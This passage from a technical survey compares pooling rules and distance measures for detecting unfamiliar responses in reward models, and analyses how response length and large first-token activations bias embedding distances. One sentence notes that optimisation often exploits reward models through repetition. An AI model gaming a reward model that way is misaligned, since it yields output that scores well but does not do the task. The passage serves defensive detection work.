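A distance from a reference set has no such remedy, because the reference responses answer other prompts. Suppose prompt means and response means are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. A response whose mean is six standard deviations out is easy to detect from the response alone. In the whole-text mean, its deviation shrinks to 0.6. The familiar texts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.91$, so the response is only 0.66 standard deviations from their average.

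Averaging over the response alone is therefore the better default for detecting unfamiliar responses. The average still depends on the prompt, because response tokens attend to prompt tokens. This is useful when an ordinary response doesn't fit its prompt, such as a paragraph about tax law in answer to a question about bread. Only the prompt's influence on the response's hidden states could reveal that mismatch.

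An unfamiliar prompt can also cause reward errors, and averaging only the response tokens may weaken the signal that the prompt is unfamiliar. Computing a separate distance for the prompt solves this better than averaging prompt and response tokens together, and it lets an engineer tell which of the two is unusual. AdaJudge also keeps a separate prompt vector, which it uses to help decide how to pool the response.

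### Comparisons inside reward models

The published comparisons measure how well each rule supports a score, and they disagree about the size of the differences.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of pooling methods in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, comparing four vectors as the input to the head. The last token gave the highest accuracy throughout training and max pooling the lowest. The end-of-sequence token, which directly follows the last token, was clearly less accurate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because LLaMA had no end-of-sequence token in pretraining, and fewer than 200,000 preference examples were not enough to learn a good representation for one. If they are right, the gap reflects LLaMA's pretraining and may not appear in current models.

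Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) report the worst result for mean pooling in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each layer of Llama2-7B to separate safe from unsafe responses, then combined the classifiers' outputs with learned weights to get the reward, instead of using a standard reward head. They sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Two other models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, judged whether the selected responses were unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage each model judged unsafe, in that order.

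| Prompts | No selection | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 32.5 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 35.7 | 31.6 / 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9 / 22.2 | 22.1 / 13.4 | 21.5 / 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2 / 68.3 | 17.7 / 43.4 | 43.4 / 77.3 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 16.4 / 65.9 | 9.5 / 42.3 | 13.2 / 53.5 |

Last-token pooling did better than mean pooling in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a wide margin. Deng and colleagues suspect that the average includes too much irrelevant information. That can't fully explain the result on Salad-Bench, where the unsafe percentage rose from 35.2% without selection to 43.4% with mean pooling. A random score would barely change the percentage, so this score must have favoured something more common in unsafe responses, perhaps a certain length or topic.

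In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between last-token and mean pooling. Their reward model handles images and video as well as text, and scores several candidate responses in one pass by joining them into a single sequence. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 model, the average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with each response's last token and 64.6% with its mean. Combining the first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%, depending on whether they joined, added or subtracted the vectors. Changing the activation function in the reward head moved the average between 60.5% and 64.8%, so the 0.2-point gap between last-token and mean pooling means very little.

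Joining the candidate responses in one sequence creates a problem for novelty detection because each response's tokens can attend to the responses before it. The same answer therefore gets a different vector, and a different distance, when its competitors or their order change. A reference set for such a model would need either the same mixture of competitors or responses scored one at a time.

### AdaJudge's combination of all three rules

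AdaJudge doesn't choose one rule. It works in two stages:

1. Two or three small transformer blocks, added on top of the base model, refine the final hidden states. A gate averages the outputs of these blocks with weights that depend on the input.
2. The model pools the refined states in three ways: the last response token, the mean of the response tokens, and learned attention over the whole text. A separate small network turns each vector into a score.
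3. A second gate, called the router, takes the three vectors and the mean of the prompt tokens, and outputs three weights that sum to one. The reward is the weighted average of the three scores.

Miao and colleagues trained all their models on HelpSteer3, which has about 40,500 human-labelled preference pairs. They tested them on RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs where one answer is objectively better. The single-rule baselines use the same base models and training data. Each cell gives accuracy on RM-Bench, then JudgeBench.

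| Base model | Last token | Mean | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 / 55.1 | 54.7 / 55.7 | 59.8 / 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 64.0 | 70.8 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 63.4 | 71.1 / 66.0 |

Contrary to the earlier findings, the mean matches or beats the last token in five of these six comparisons, even though the baseline mean covers the prompt as well as the response.

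AdaJudge has the best accuracy overall in every case, but the combination of pooling rules may not be the reason. For Qwen3-4B, Miao and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

| Qwen3-4B variant | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no added blocks | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| Three rules with router, no added blocks | 69.8 | 62.6 |
| Mean, with added blocks | 67.4 | 64.3 |
| Learned attention, with added blocks | 69.5 | 65.1 |
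| Three rules with router, with added blocks | 70.8 | 66.0 |

Without the added blocks, the router is 0.4 points better than the plain mean on one benchmark and 1.4 points worse on the other. With them, it beats learned attention alone by about one point on each. Combining the rules seems to help only a little, and the gain depends on the added blocks.

The best pooling rule also seems to depend on the model, not just the kind of task. On the safety part of RM-Bench, the plain mean beat the last token by 85.8% to 80.8% with Qwen3-4B, but with the three added blocks on top, the last token won by 84.7% to 77.0%. With Phi-3.5-mini, the last token was ahead even without added blocks.

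Some of the largest gaps also come from few examples. JudgeBench's coding scores differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies about 42 pairs. With Qwen3-4B, mean pooling scores 81.0% on coding and last-token pooling scores 61.9%, a difference of eight pairs.

On average, the router gave the last token a small weight in every domain. It favoured attention pooling on maths and code and shifted towards mean pooling on safety. Miao and colleagues conclude that the last token alone generally isn't enough. The router's weights may not support this conclusion, because they multiply scores from three separate networks. If the last-token network's scores varied ten times as much as the others', a weight of 0.1 would still give it a large influence on the reward.

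One difference in training may account for part of the disagreement among all these studies. With a linear head on the final layer, the gradient of the score at token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h(L, t)} = \alpha_t\, w.$$

Mean pooling spreads the direct gradient across all tokens instead of giving it all to the last one, so the model can learn to put evidence about quality at every position. Yang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the base model separately for each pooling rule, and the rules performed similarly. Deng and colleagues fitted classifiers to hidden states that had not adapted to either rule, and mean pooling did badly. Fine-tuning can't explain all the differences between these results, since Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned for each rule and last-token pooling still did better.

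An engineer who adds a detector to a finished reward model is in the same position as Deng and colleagues. If the reward head uses only the last token, a final-layer mean consists mostly of hidden states that the head never used, so they are probably poor evidence about quality. They may be better evidence about novelty, because the preference loss had no direct effect on them and they may keep more of what the model learned in pretraining.

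### Pooling outside reward models

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison of pooling rules. It covers 19 rules in three decoders (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). The rules include the last token, the first token, the mean, the maximum, averages over the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens, attention-weighted averages, and averages over selected parts of speech. A fault in the grammar parser made one rule identical to the mean, which leaves 18 distinct rules.

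The task is to decide whether a passage has a certain property. The 17 properties include academic tone, toxicity, hedging, frustration and numerical precision. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, which limits the effect of length. For each property and pooling rule, Agarwal trained a linear classifier on 700 passages with the property and 700 without, and measured its AUROC on held-out passages.

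Hierarchical pooling over windows of tokens did best, with an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap is small partly because the average includes six properties that every rule detected with an AUROC above 0.90. On six properties of medium difficulty, including toxicity and frustration, the best rule led the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Plain averaging and attention-weighted averaging were also near the top in all three models. The first token was among the worst, as expected in a causal model.

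Last-token pooling was less consistent across models than mean pooling. Its average AUROC varied by 0.026, with a sharp drop on Mistral, while mean pooling's varied by less than 0.009. Results for last-token pooling from only one model could easily be misleading.

Agarwal reports that the rankings hardly change with the layer, with rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990 between the three layers tested in each model. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is computed over all combinations of property and rule and so mostly reflects that easy properties are easy at every layer. If the 17 properties differed so much in difficulty that their AUROCs never overlapped, completely reversing the order of the 19 rules within every property would still give a correlation of 0.993. The real AUROCs do overlap, but the example shows how little such a correlation depends on the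 order of the rules. For contrast and causation, two of the hardest properties, agreement between layers was poor on Llama and Gemma. Agarwal attributes this to classifiers that were close to chance, which is plausible, but the best rule for a given property could still change with depth.

The choice of pooling also mattered less than the method of computing the classifying direction. Switching between two common methods changed the AUROC by about 0.15, roughly ten times the gap between the best pooling rule and last-token pooling. Something similar may be true of novelty detection, where switching from cosine to Mahalanobis distance could easily matter more than switching from last-token to mean pooling.

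NV-Embed, a text-embedding model that Nvidia built from a decoder and released in 2024, uses a more elaborate kind of attention pooling called a latent attention layer. Each token's hidden state attends to a fixed set of learned vectors, and the layer returns a weighted average of those vectors for each token. A small network then processes these averages, and the model takes the mean over tokens. In Nvidia's tests, this worked better for search and other embedding tasks than the plain mean or the end-of-sequence token.

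Such a layer can make novel inputs harder to detect because, in its basic form, it always outputs a mixture of vectors learned from familiar text, even when the hidden state is very unusual. A residual connection around the layer would let some of what is unusual reach the output. Without one, a novelty detector should take its vector from before the layer.

### Why preference accuracy doesn't settle the question

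All the comparisons of pooling methods inside reward models test whether a pooled vector supports a good score. A linear head computes that score from a single direction learned from labels, while a distance uses every direction and no labels.

The pooling that predicts preferences best can be no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar responses. Suppose familiar responses differ only in quality, and unfamiliar ones have the same range of quality but also contain garbled text. If the last-token vector encodes quality exactly and the garbling not at all, a reward head on this vector orders every preference pair correctly, but a distance computed from it has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the mean encodes the garbling clearly but quality with a lot of noise. A distance computed from the mean separates the two groups almost perfectly, even though a head trained on it makes many mistakes.

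Max pooling came last in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. One extreme value from a single token can dominate a dimension of the pooled vector, which is a drawback when judging overall quality but might help to detect a response with one very strange token. Cheng and colleagues measured only preference accuracy, so their result doesn't rule out this use.

Making a pooled vector better at predicting preferences could make its distance less useful. Miao and colleagues took the difference between the pooled vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, and measured its cosine similarity with the direction in which the reward rises fastest. AdaJudge's added blocks raised this similarity for mean and attention pooling, but for the last token it stayed flat or fell. The square of the cosine is the share of the difference's squared length that lies along the direction of fastest reward increase.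 As this share grows, a smaller share lies in directions that the score ignores, where a distance could add new information. The measurement used ordinary preference pairs, so the result may differ for unfamiliar responses.

### Scoring every token before averaging

With a linear head, the order of pooling and scoring doesn't matter. The score of the pooled vector equals the weighted average of the tokens' scores:

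$$w^\top \sum_t \alpha_t\, h(\ell, t) = \sum_t \alpha_t\, w^\top h(\ell, t).$$

Distances aren't linear, so for them the order does matter. Instead of pooling the hidden states and measuring one distance, an engineer can measure a distance for every token and average the results. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, do this with squared Mahalanobis distance:

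$$U(\ell) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(h(\ell, t) - \mu_\ell\big)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(h(\ell, t) - \mu_\ell\big),$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance of individual token vectors at layer $\ell$.

In this three-token example, the familiar tokens have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 along each of two axes, and no correlation between the axes.

| | Response A | Response B |
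|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | $(3, 0),\ (-3, 0),\ (0, 0)$ | $(2, 0),\ (2, 0),\ (2, 0)$ |
| Average vector | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Squared distance of the average | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the squared distances | $(9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6$ | 4 |

Pooling first makes A look perfectly ordinary, because its two unusual tokens cancel. Measuring first makes A the stranger response of the two.

The gap between the two methods has an exact form. If both use the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and $\bar z$ is the mean of the token vectors, then

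$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_M\big(h(\ell, t)\big) = D_M(\bar z) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(h(\ell, t) - \bar z\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(\ell, t) - \bar z\big).$$

The average distance of the token embeddings equals the distance of their average plus their spread within the response. All 6 units of A's average distance come from spread, while B has no spread.

In practice, a detector that pools first uses the covariance of pooled vectors, which is much smaller than that of single tokens. This gives it an advantage of its own. Suppose every response has 100 tokens whose values along one direction are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of a response then has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the average squared distance of its tokens has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The table shows how far each measure moves from normal,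 in its own standard deviations.

| Change to the response | Pool first | Measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Every token shifts by 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| One token shifts by 10 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

Pooling the tokens before measuring distance is better at detecting a small change throughout the response, such as an odd register, while measuring the distance for every token is better at detecting a few very strange tokens, such as a burst of garbled text. Neighbouring tokens in real text are correlated, which reduces the advantage of pooling first on small, widespread changes, but each method should still be better at its own case.

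The token-level method could miss repetition. If a response repeats one ordinary phrase forty times, each token may look ordinary, so the average distance stays normal. The hidden states also depend on the earlier copies of the phrase, however, so the tokens may not look entirely ordinary. The mean vector would be unusual, because a normal response averages over varied content. Repetition is common when optimisation exploits a reward model, which is a good reason to keep the pooled distance.

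Vazhentsev and colleagues designed the method to find wrong answers, not unfamiliar text. Their reference set therefore contains only tokens from responses that pass a correctness test, so the distance measures how much a response differs from the tokens of good answers. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets of summaries, maths problems and several kinds of questions. Earlier work had found that pooled distances did worse than trivial baselines at this task, but Vazhentsev and colleagues report that token-level distances match or beat the leading alternatives.

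Because the best layer can change with the task, Vazhentsev and colleagues compute $U(\ell)$ at every layer and train a model to combine the results:

1. They split the labelled responses into two parts and use one part to estimate the mean and covariance at each layer.
2. They compute the average token distance at every layer for the responses in the other part.
3. Distances at different layers are highly correlated, which makes a regression unstable. They therefore reduce them to ten principal components, the combinations along which the distances vary most.
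4. They fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from these components, in some versions together with the probability that the model gave to its answer.
5. They estimate the means and covariances again from all the labelled responses.

The regression can give a negative weight to a layer where wrong answers lie closer to the reference set, which a plain average over layers can't do. But it needs quality labels, which for a reward model would be the known reward errors on a sample of responses. The weights would suit the kinds of error in that sample, and responses that exploit the reward model in a new way could have a different pattern of distances across the layers.

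Token-level distances also make the covariance easier to estimate. A thousand reference responses give only 1,000 pooled vectors, too few to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix. If each response has 300 tokens, the same responses give 300,000 token vectors, though tokens from one response are far from independent. Measuring every token adds about 0.2% to the computation needed to run an eight-billion-parameter model if done at one layer, and about 7% if done at all 32.

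## How response length changes pooled embeddings and distances

The mean of many token vectors varies less than the mean of a few. The mean vector of a 500-token response therefore tends to lie closer to the centre of the reference set than that of a 20-token response, even if both responses are equally ordinary. Without a correction for length, a detector can flag ordinary short responses and miss unusual long ones.

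To see how large the effect is, split each hidden state at a given layer into three parts:

$$h_t = \mu + c + \varepsilon_t.$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all responses and causes anisotropy. The vector $c$ is the response's own content, which stays the same from token to token and averages zero over the reference set. The remainder, $\varepsilon_t$, changes with each word and its role in the sentence. It may carry plenty of meaning, but for a vector that should describe the whole response it acts as noise. Suppose that the noise terms are independent with mean zero and covariance $E$, and that content has covariance $C$ across responses. With pooling weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one,

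$$z = \mu + c + \sum_t \alpha_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z) = C + \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\Big) E.$$

Pooling does not change $\mu$ or $c$, but it multiplies the noise covariance by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ tokens and 1 for the last token, regardless of response length. Attention pooling falls in between. For example, if one token in a 100-token response has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the sum is 0.253, so the pooled vector is about as noisy as a plain mean of four tokens.

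### Two illustrations with invented numbers

For cosine similarity, leave out content, give $\mu$ a length of 10, and give the noise a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 in each of $d = 4096$ dimensions. After mean pooling, the noise has a squared length of about $4096/n$ and is nearly at right angles to $\mu$, so

$$\cos(z, \mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2} \approx 41.$$

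| Tokens in the response | Cosine similarity to $\mu$ | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The distance falls by a factor of ten even though the responses differ only in length. With last-token pooling, the similarity in this model would be 0.15 at every length.

For Mahalanobis distance, let content have a variance of 1 and token noise a variance of 100 in every dimension, and let all reference responses have 200 tokens. The reference variance is then $1 + 100/200 = 1.5$ per dimension. For an ordinary response with $n$ tokens, the expected squared distance, as a multiple of the value at 200 tokens, is

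$$\frac{1 + 100/n}{1.5}.$$

The expected squared distance is 2.0 times that of a 200-token response at 50 tokens and 0.73 times at 1,000. These differences are large relative to random variation, which averages out across dimensions, while length changes every dimension's contribution in the same direction. With 4,096 dimensions and Gaussian vectors, the squared distance of a 200-token response has a standard deviation of only 2.2% of its mean. An ordinary 50-token response would be about 45 standard deviations above that mean.

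The size of this effect in a real model depends on the ratio of token variance to content variance. If the token variance were 1 instead of 100, the 50-token response would have only 1.015 times the reference value.

Mixing lengths in the reference set doesn't help much. If half the reference responses have 50 tokens and half have 1,000, the reference variance is 2.05, and the multiples become 1.46 for the short responses and 0.54 for the long ones.

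Independence is the least realistic assumption, since neighbouring tokens share a sentence and a topic. If the noise instead has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, decaying geometrically as tokens get farther apart, the multiples in the Mahalanobis example become 3.2 at 50 tokens and 0.29 at 1,000. They change because correlated noise averages out more slowly. Noise that is identical at every token never averages out, so it behaves like content and the length effect disappears.

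### Mitra and Kumar's measurements

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the corresponding formula for two mean vectors over $m$ and $n$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}.$$

One study tested claims that code models represent other programming languages by way of Python. It used 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The "Python proximity" of a Java, JavaScript or Go solution is its similarity to the Python solution minus its average similarity to the solutions in the other two languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shorter token count to the longer one explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in Python proximity. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens explained almost no additional variance.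 For translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in similarity between English and French, and 33% between English and German.

These correlations are good evidence that length affects mean-pooled cosine similarity, but Mitra and Kumar's explanation is less reliable. They argue that Python looks close to the other languages because its solutions have the fewest tokens. In their own formula, however, a shorter text has a lower similarity to everything, so Python's brevity should make it look more distant.

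They also treat $\rho$ as a measure of anisotropy, although it is the ratio of noise to the shared vector and so gets smaller as anisotropy grows. Nor does a larger $\rho$ always mean a larger length effect. For two texts of equal length, the cosine is $1/(1 + \rho/n)$, and doubling both lengths has these effects:

| $\rho/n$ before doubling | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
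| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The cosine is most sensitive to length when $\rho$ is near $n$, and the sensitivity vanishes at both extremes.

Mitra and Kumar tested CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, by pairing 400 captions of varying length with one fixed image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in caption-image similarity when they used the end-of-sequence token as the caption embedding, but less than 1% when they used the mean over tokens. They attribute the weak effect under mean pooling to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes $\rho$ small, but low anisotropy makes $\rho$ large. A very large $\rho$ would also give almost no length effect, so the result could still fit the formula, but checking this requires measuring $\rho$. A simpler possible explanation is that the average caption vector is nearly at right angles to the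 image vector, which would keep their cosine near zero at any caption length.

Their test on random vectors has a similar problem. Their derivation assumes that the shared vector is far longer than the noise, so that $\rho$ is well below 1, but the test uses the same settings as the cosine illustration above, where $\rho \approx 41$. With $\rho = 0.1$, two 20-token means would have a cosine of 0.995, so length could change it very little. Length could still explain most of the variance, because explained variance is a proportion and doesn't measure the size of the differences.

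Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the cosine with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two texts' full sets of token vectors without pooling. On CodeLlama-7B, length and the other two predictors explained 72% of the variance in the cosine and 13% of the variance in CKA. But CKA needs matching tokens in the two texts, so it can't measure how far a response lies from a thousand unrelated ones. Their formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a large shared vector could explain the nearly perfect alignment of 0.9997 they found in Mistral-7B.

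### Cutting the same text to different lengths

Long and short texts usually also differ in content, so the cleanest test of length is to shorten the same text. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. They computed the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length.

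With mean pooling over the last layer of DeBERTa-v3, an encoder that hadn't been trained to compare sentences, the average cosine similarity between comments cut to the same length rose steadily from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. For unit vectors, the average cosine to the centroid is close to the square root of this similarity, so the average cosine distance from the centroid fell from about 0.049 to 0.016. Training an encoder for sentence similarity didn't reliably prevent the effect. For one such encoder, BGE, the similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while for another, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

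The rise in DeBERTa was eight times as large as an effect Liu had reported earlier, in which comments by conservative users on one forum became more alike after late 2022 while comments by liberal users on another did not. But the conservative comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. To measure how much length contributed, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. On Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the same measure suggested that answers on two technical forums had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. But the answers had only grown longer, and the placebo series rose slightly more than the real one.

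If the model at the start of this section is right, subtracting the mean vector should leave only content and noise. Both are independent between comments, so the average cosine should be near zero at every length. Liu and Shu instead found that very short comments were still similar to each other, as were very long ones. After they subtracted the corpus mean, the similarity in DeBERTa was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

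So length changes where the average vector lies as well as how much the vectors vary around it. If $\mu(n)$ is the average vector of ordinary responses with $n$ tokens, the squared Mahalanobis distance gains a term

$$\big(\mu(n) - \mu\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(n) - \mu\big),$$

which can increase for very long responses as well as very short ones. The noise term shrinks as responses get longer, so the two effects can oppose each other. Whether long responses end up nearer or further away is something an engineer has to measure for each model. Even the simple cosine can go either way. On Stack Exchange, similarity rose with length in DeBERTa but fell in mpnet up to about 40 words.

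### Length or variety

Longer texts usually contain more varied material, and this variety may affect embedding distances more than the number of tokens does. To separate the two effects, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, built longer texts by repeating a single sentence, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the corpus. With ten sentences per text, drawn from paper abstracts, joining random sentences reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repetition did. Joining consecutive sentences had an effect between the two.

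Gao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is semantic shift, meaning changes of topic within a text. They define it as the sum of the cosine distances between consecutive sentences, multiplied by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. Their supporting theorem treats a text's vector as the average of $k$ unit-length sentence vectors. If $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance between those sentences, the average distance from the text's vector to its own sentences is

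$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

Ten sentences with an average distance of 0.4 from one another would lie, on average, 0.2 from the text's vector. Real encoders process the whole text at once, so the formula is only an approximation, but the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.88 in a test on joined sentences. A second theorem says that pooling always brings texts closer together, but for $n$ texts and a distance based on plain dot products, the formula gives a reduction of at most $1/n$ of the original average distance. Most of the effect on cosine distance must therefore come from the pooled vectors becoming shorter, which raises the cosine between them.

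The repetition result fits the variance formula if we count independent pieces of material instead of tokens. Repeating a sentence adds tokens but little independent noise, so averaging over the extra tokens barely reduces the variance. In the Mahalanobis illustration, suppose a 400-token response repeats one ten-token phrase forty times, with identical hidden states in each copy. Its variance is $1 + 100/10 = 11$ per dimension, while an ordinary 400-token response has 1.25. The repetitive response therefore has nearly nine times the expected squared distance of an ordinary response of the same length, which could help detect repetition. In a real model the hidden states change from copy to copy, so the difference would be smaller.

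### Large activations on the first token

The average vector changes with length partly because the first token of a text often has an enormous hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries of the hidden states are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The large entries occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, and their values barely depend on the text. Replacing them with their average values did not hurt the model's performance, but setting them to zero broke the model.

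If $a$ is the first token's hidden state and $z_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the other tokens, the mean over the whole text is

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\,a + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) z_{\text{rest}}.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the two large entries average 2,557 and −1,507, so $a$ has a length of about 3,000. A token whose entries were all of median size would have a length of 13. The first token therefore adds a vector of length 30 to the mean of a 100-token text, but only 3 to the mean of a 1,000-token text. The short text's mean points mostly in the direction of $a$, whatever the text is about.

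A Mahalanobis distance accounts for this only if the reference set covers a range of lengths. The larger entry has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so if every reference text has 200 tokens, it contributes $12.8 \pm 0.7$ to the mean. In a 100-token text it contributes about 25.6, which is 18 standard deviations from the reference average if nothing else varies in that dimension. A wider range of lengths in the reference set would make the variance in that dimension much larger and the distance much smaller.

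The problem is worst in the intermediate layers, which otherwise look promising for novelty detection. In LLaMA2-7B, the large activations appear at layer 2 and last until layer 30 of 32. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in six models in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. The first token's hidden state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 early in the stack, and the tokens became similar in size again only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's hidden state also has nearly the same direction for every input.

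Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also show that this one token can cause the dip in token entropy that Skean and colleagues found in middle layers. When they removed the feed-forward output that creates the large activation in LLaMA3-8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

A mean over the response alone leaves out the first token of the text, which belongs to the prompt or is a special start token. This removes most of the problem in models such as LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has large activations. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, large activations also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of", mostly early in the text but possibly within the response. Their position can also depend on whether the software adds a start token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its large activation at the start token if there is one, and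 otherwise at the first full stop. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models trained without a start token also give the first position unusual attention, so omitting that token from the input does not solve the problem.

A $1/n$ term could even produce the U-shape that Liu and Shu found. If the average vector shifts in proportion to $1/n$, subtracting the corpus mean leaves a shift proportional to $1/n - 1/n_0$, where $n_0$ is the length at which the two cancel. Ignoring content, the average cosine between two texts of length $n$ is then

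$$\frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad x = k\,n\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n_0}\right)^2.$$

With $n_0$ set to 40 words and $k$ chosen to match the measured 0.337 at ten words, the formula gives 0.31 at 150 words, close to the measured 0.321. The agreement may be a coincidence, because two of the three measured values went into choosing the constants, and because DeBERTa is an encoder, while the work on large activations described here used decoders.

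### The last token's fading view of a long response

Last-token pooling avoids the averaging effect, but in a long response, an early passage may have little influence on the last token's hidden state.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, put an upper limit on that influence. Let $v_i$ be the vector of input token $i$ before the first layer and $y_j$ the final hidden state at token $j$. Let $A$ be a matrix whose entry $A_{j,i}$ tracks how much attention and residual connections carry from token $i$ to token $j$ through all the layers. Each row of $A$ sums to one. Then

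$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le K A_{n,i}, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial \bar y}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le \frac{K}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the final hidden states and $K$ depends on the network's depth and weights. The limit for the last token uses a single entry of $A$, while the limit for the mean uses a whole column. Ding and colleagues conclude that the mean preserves early tokens better.

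Summed over all input tokens, however, both limits equal $K$, so mean pooling only distributes the sensitivity differently. Suppose each token in a 300-token text draws equally on itself and all earlier tokens, so that $A_{j,i} = 1/j$. The last-token limit is then $K/300$ for every input token. The limit for the mean is 6.3 times as high at the first token, drops below the last-token limit at about the 110th token, and is 1/300 of it at the final token. The mean therefore has an advantage only in roughly the first third of the text.

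Ding and colleagues also cite a limiting case in which, with enough layers, all the weight in every row of $A$ falls on the first token. The columns for all other tokens go to zero, so the last token becomes insensitive to them, and the upper limit on the mean's sensitivity to them goes to zero too. The proof also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word would normally change them. $K$ can grow exponentially with depth, so the true sensitivity may be far below either upper limit.

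Their experiments support the practical concern more directly. They built long inputs by joining sentences with similar human similarity ratings, and found that last-token embeddings predicted the ratings much worse as the inputs grew, while mean embeddings remained predictive. In a search task with scientific claims, Mistral-7B scored 42.1 out of 100 with mean pooling and 0.35 with last-token pooling. Mistral-7B had not been trained to summarise a text in its last token. Reward training encourages the last token to summarise features that affect preferences, so the gap should be smaller in a reward model, at least for those features.

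The last token's constant noise factor of 1 also doesn't guarantee that distances stay constant as length changes. The factor describes only what pooling adds. The last hidden state is computed by attention over $n$ tokens, so its distribution can change with $n$. In Mitra and Kumar's CLIP test, length had its larger effect on the end-of-sequence token.

### Corrections and what they cost

The most direct correction is to compare each response with familiar responses of similar length. Liu and Shu divided comments into five length groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, and averaged the results. In DeBERTa, the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users dropped from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

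Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each length group would take thousands of reference responses per group. It takes less data to keep one reference set and convert each distance to a percentile among held-out familiar responses of similar length. Even then, with 1,000 held-out responses in five equal groups, only two responses in each group lie above the 99th percentile. Responses longer than any familiar one have no comparison group.

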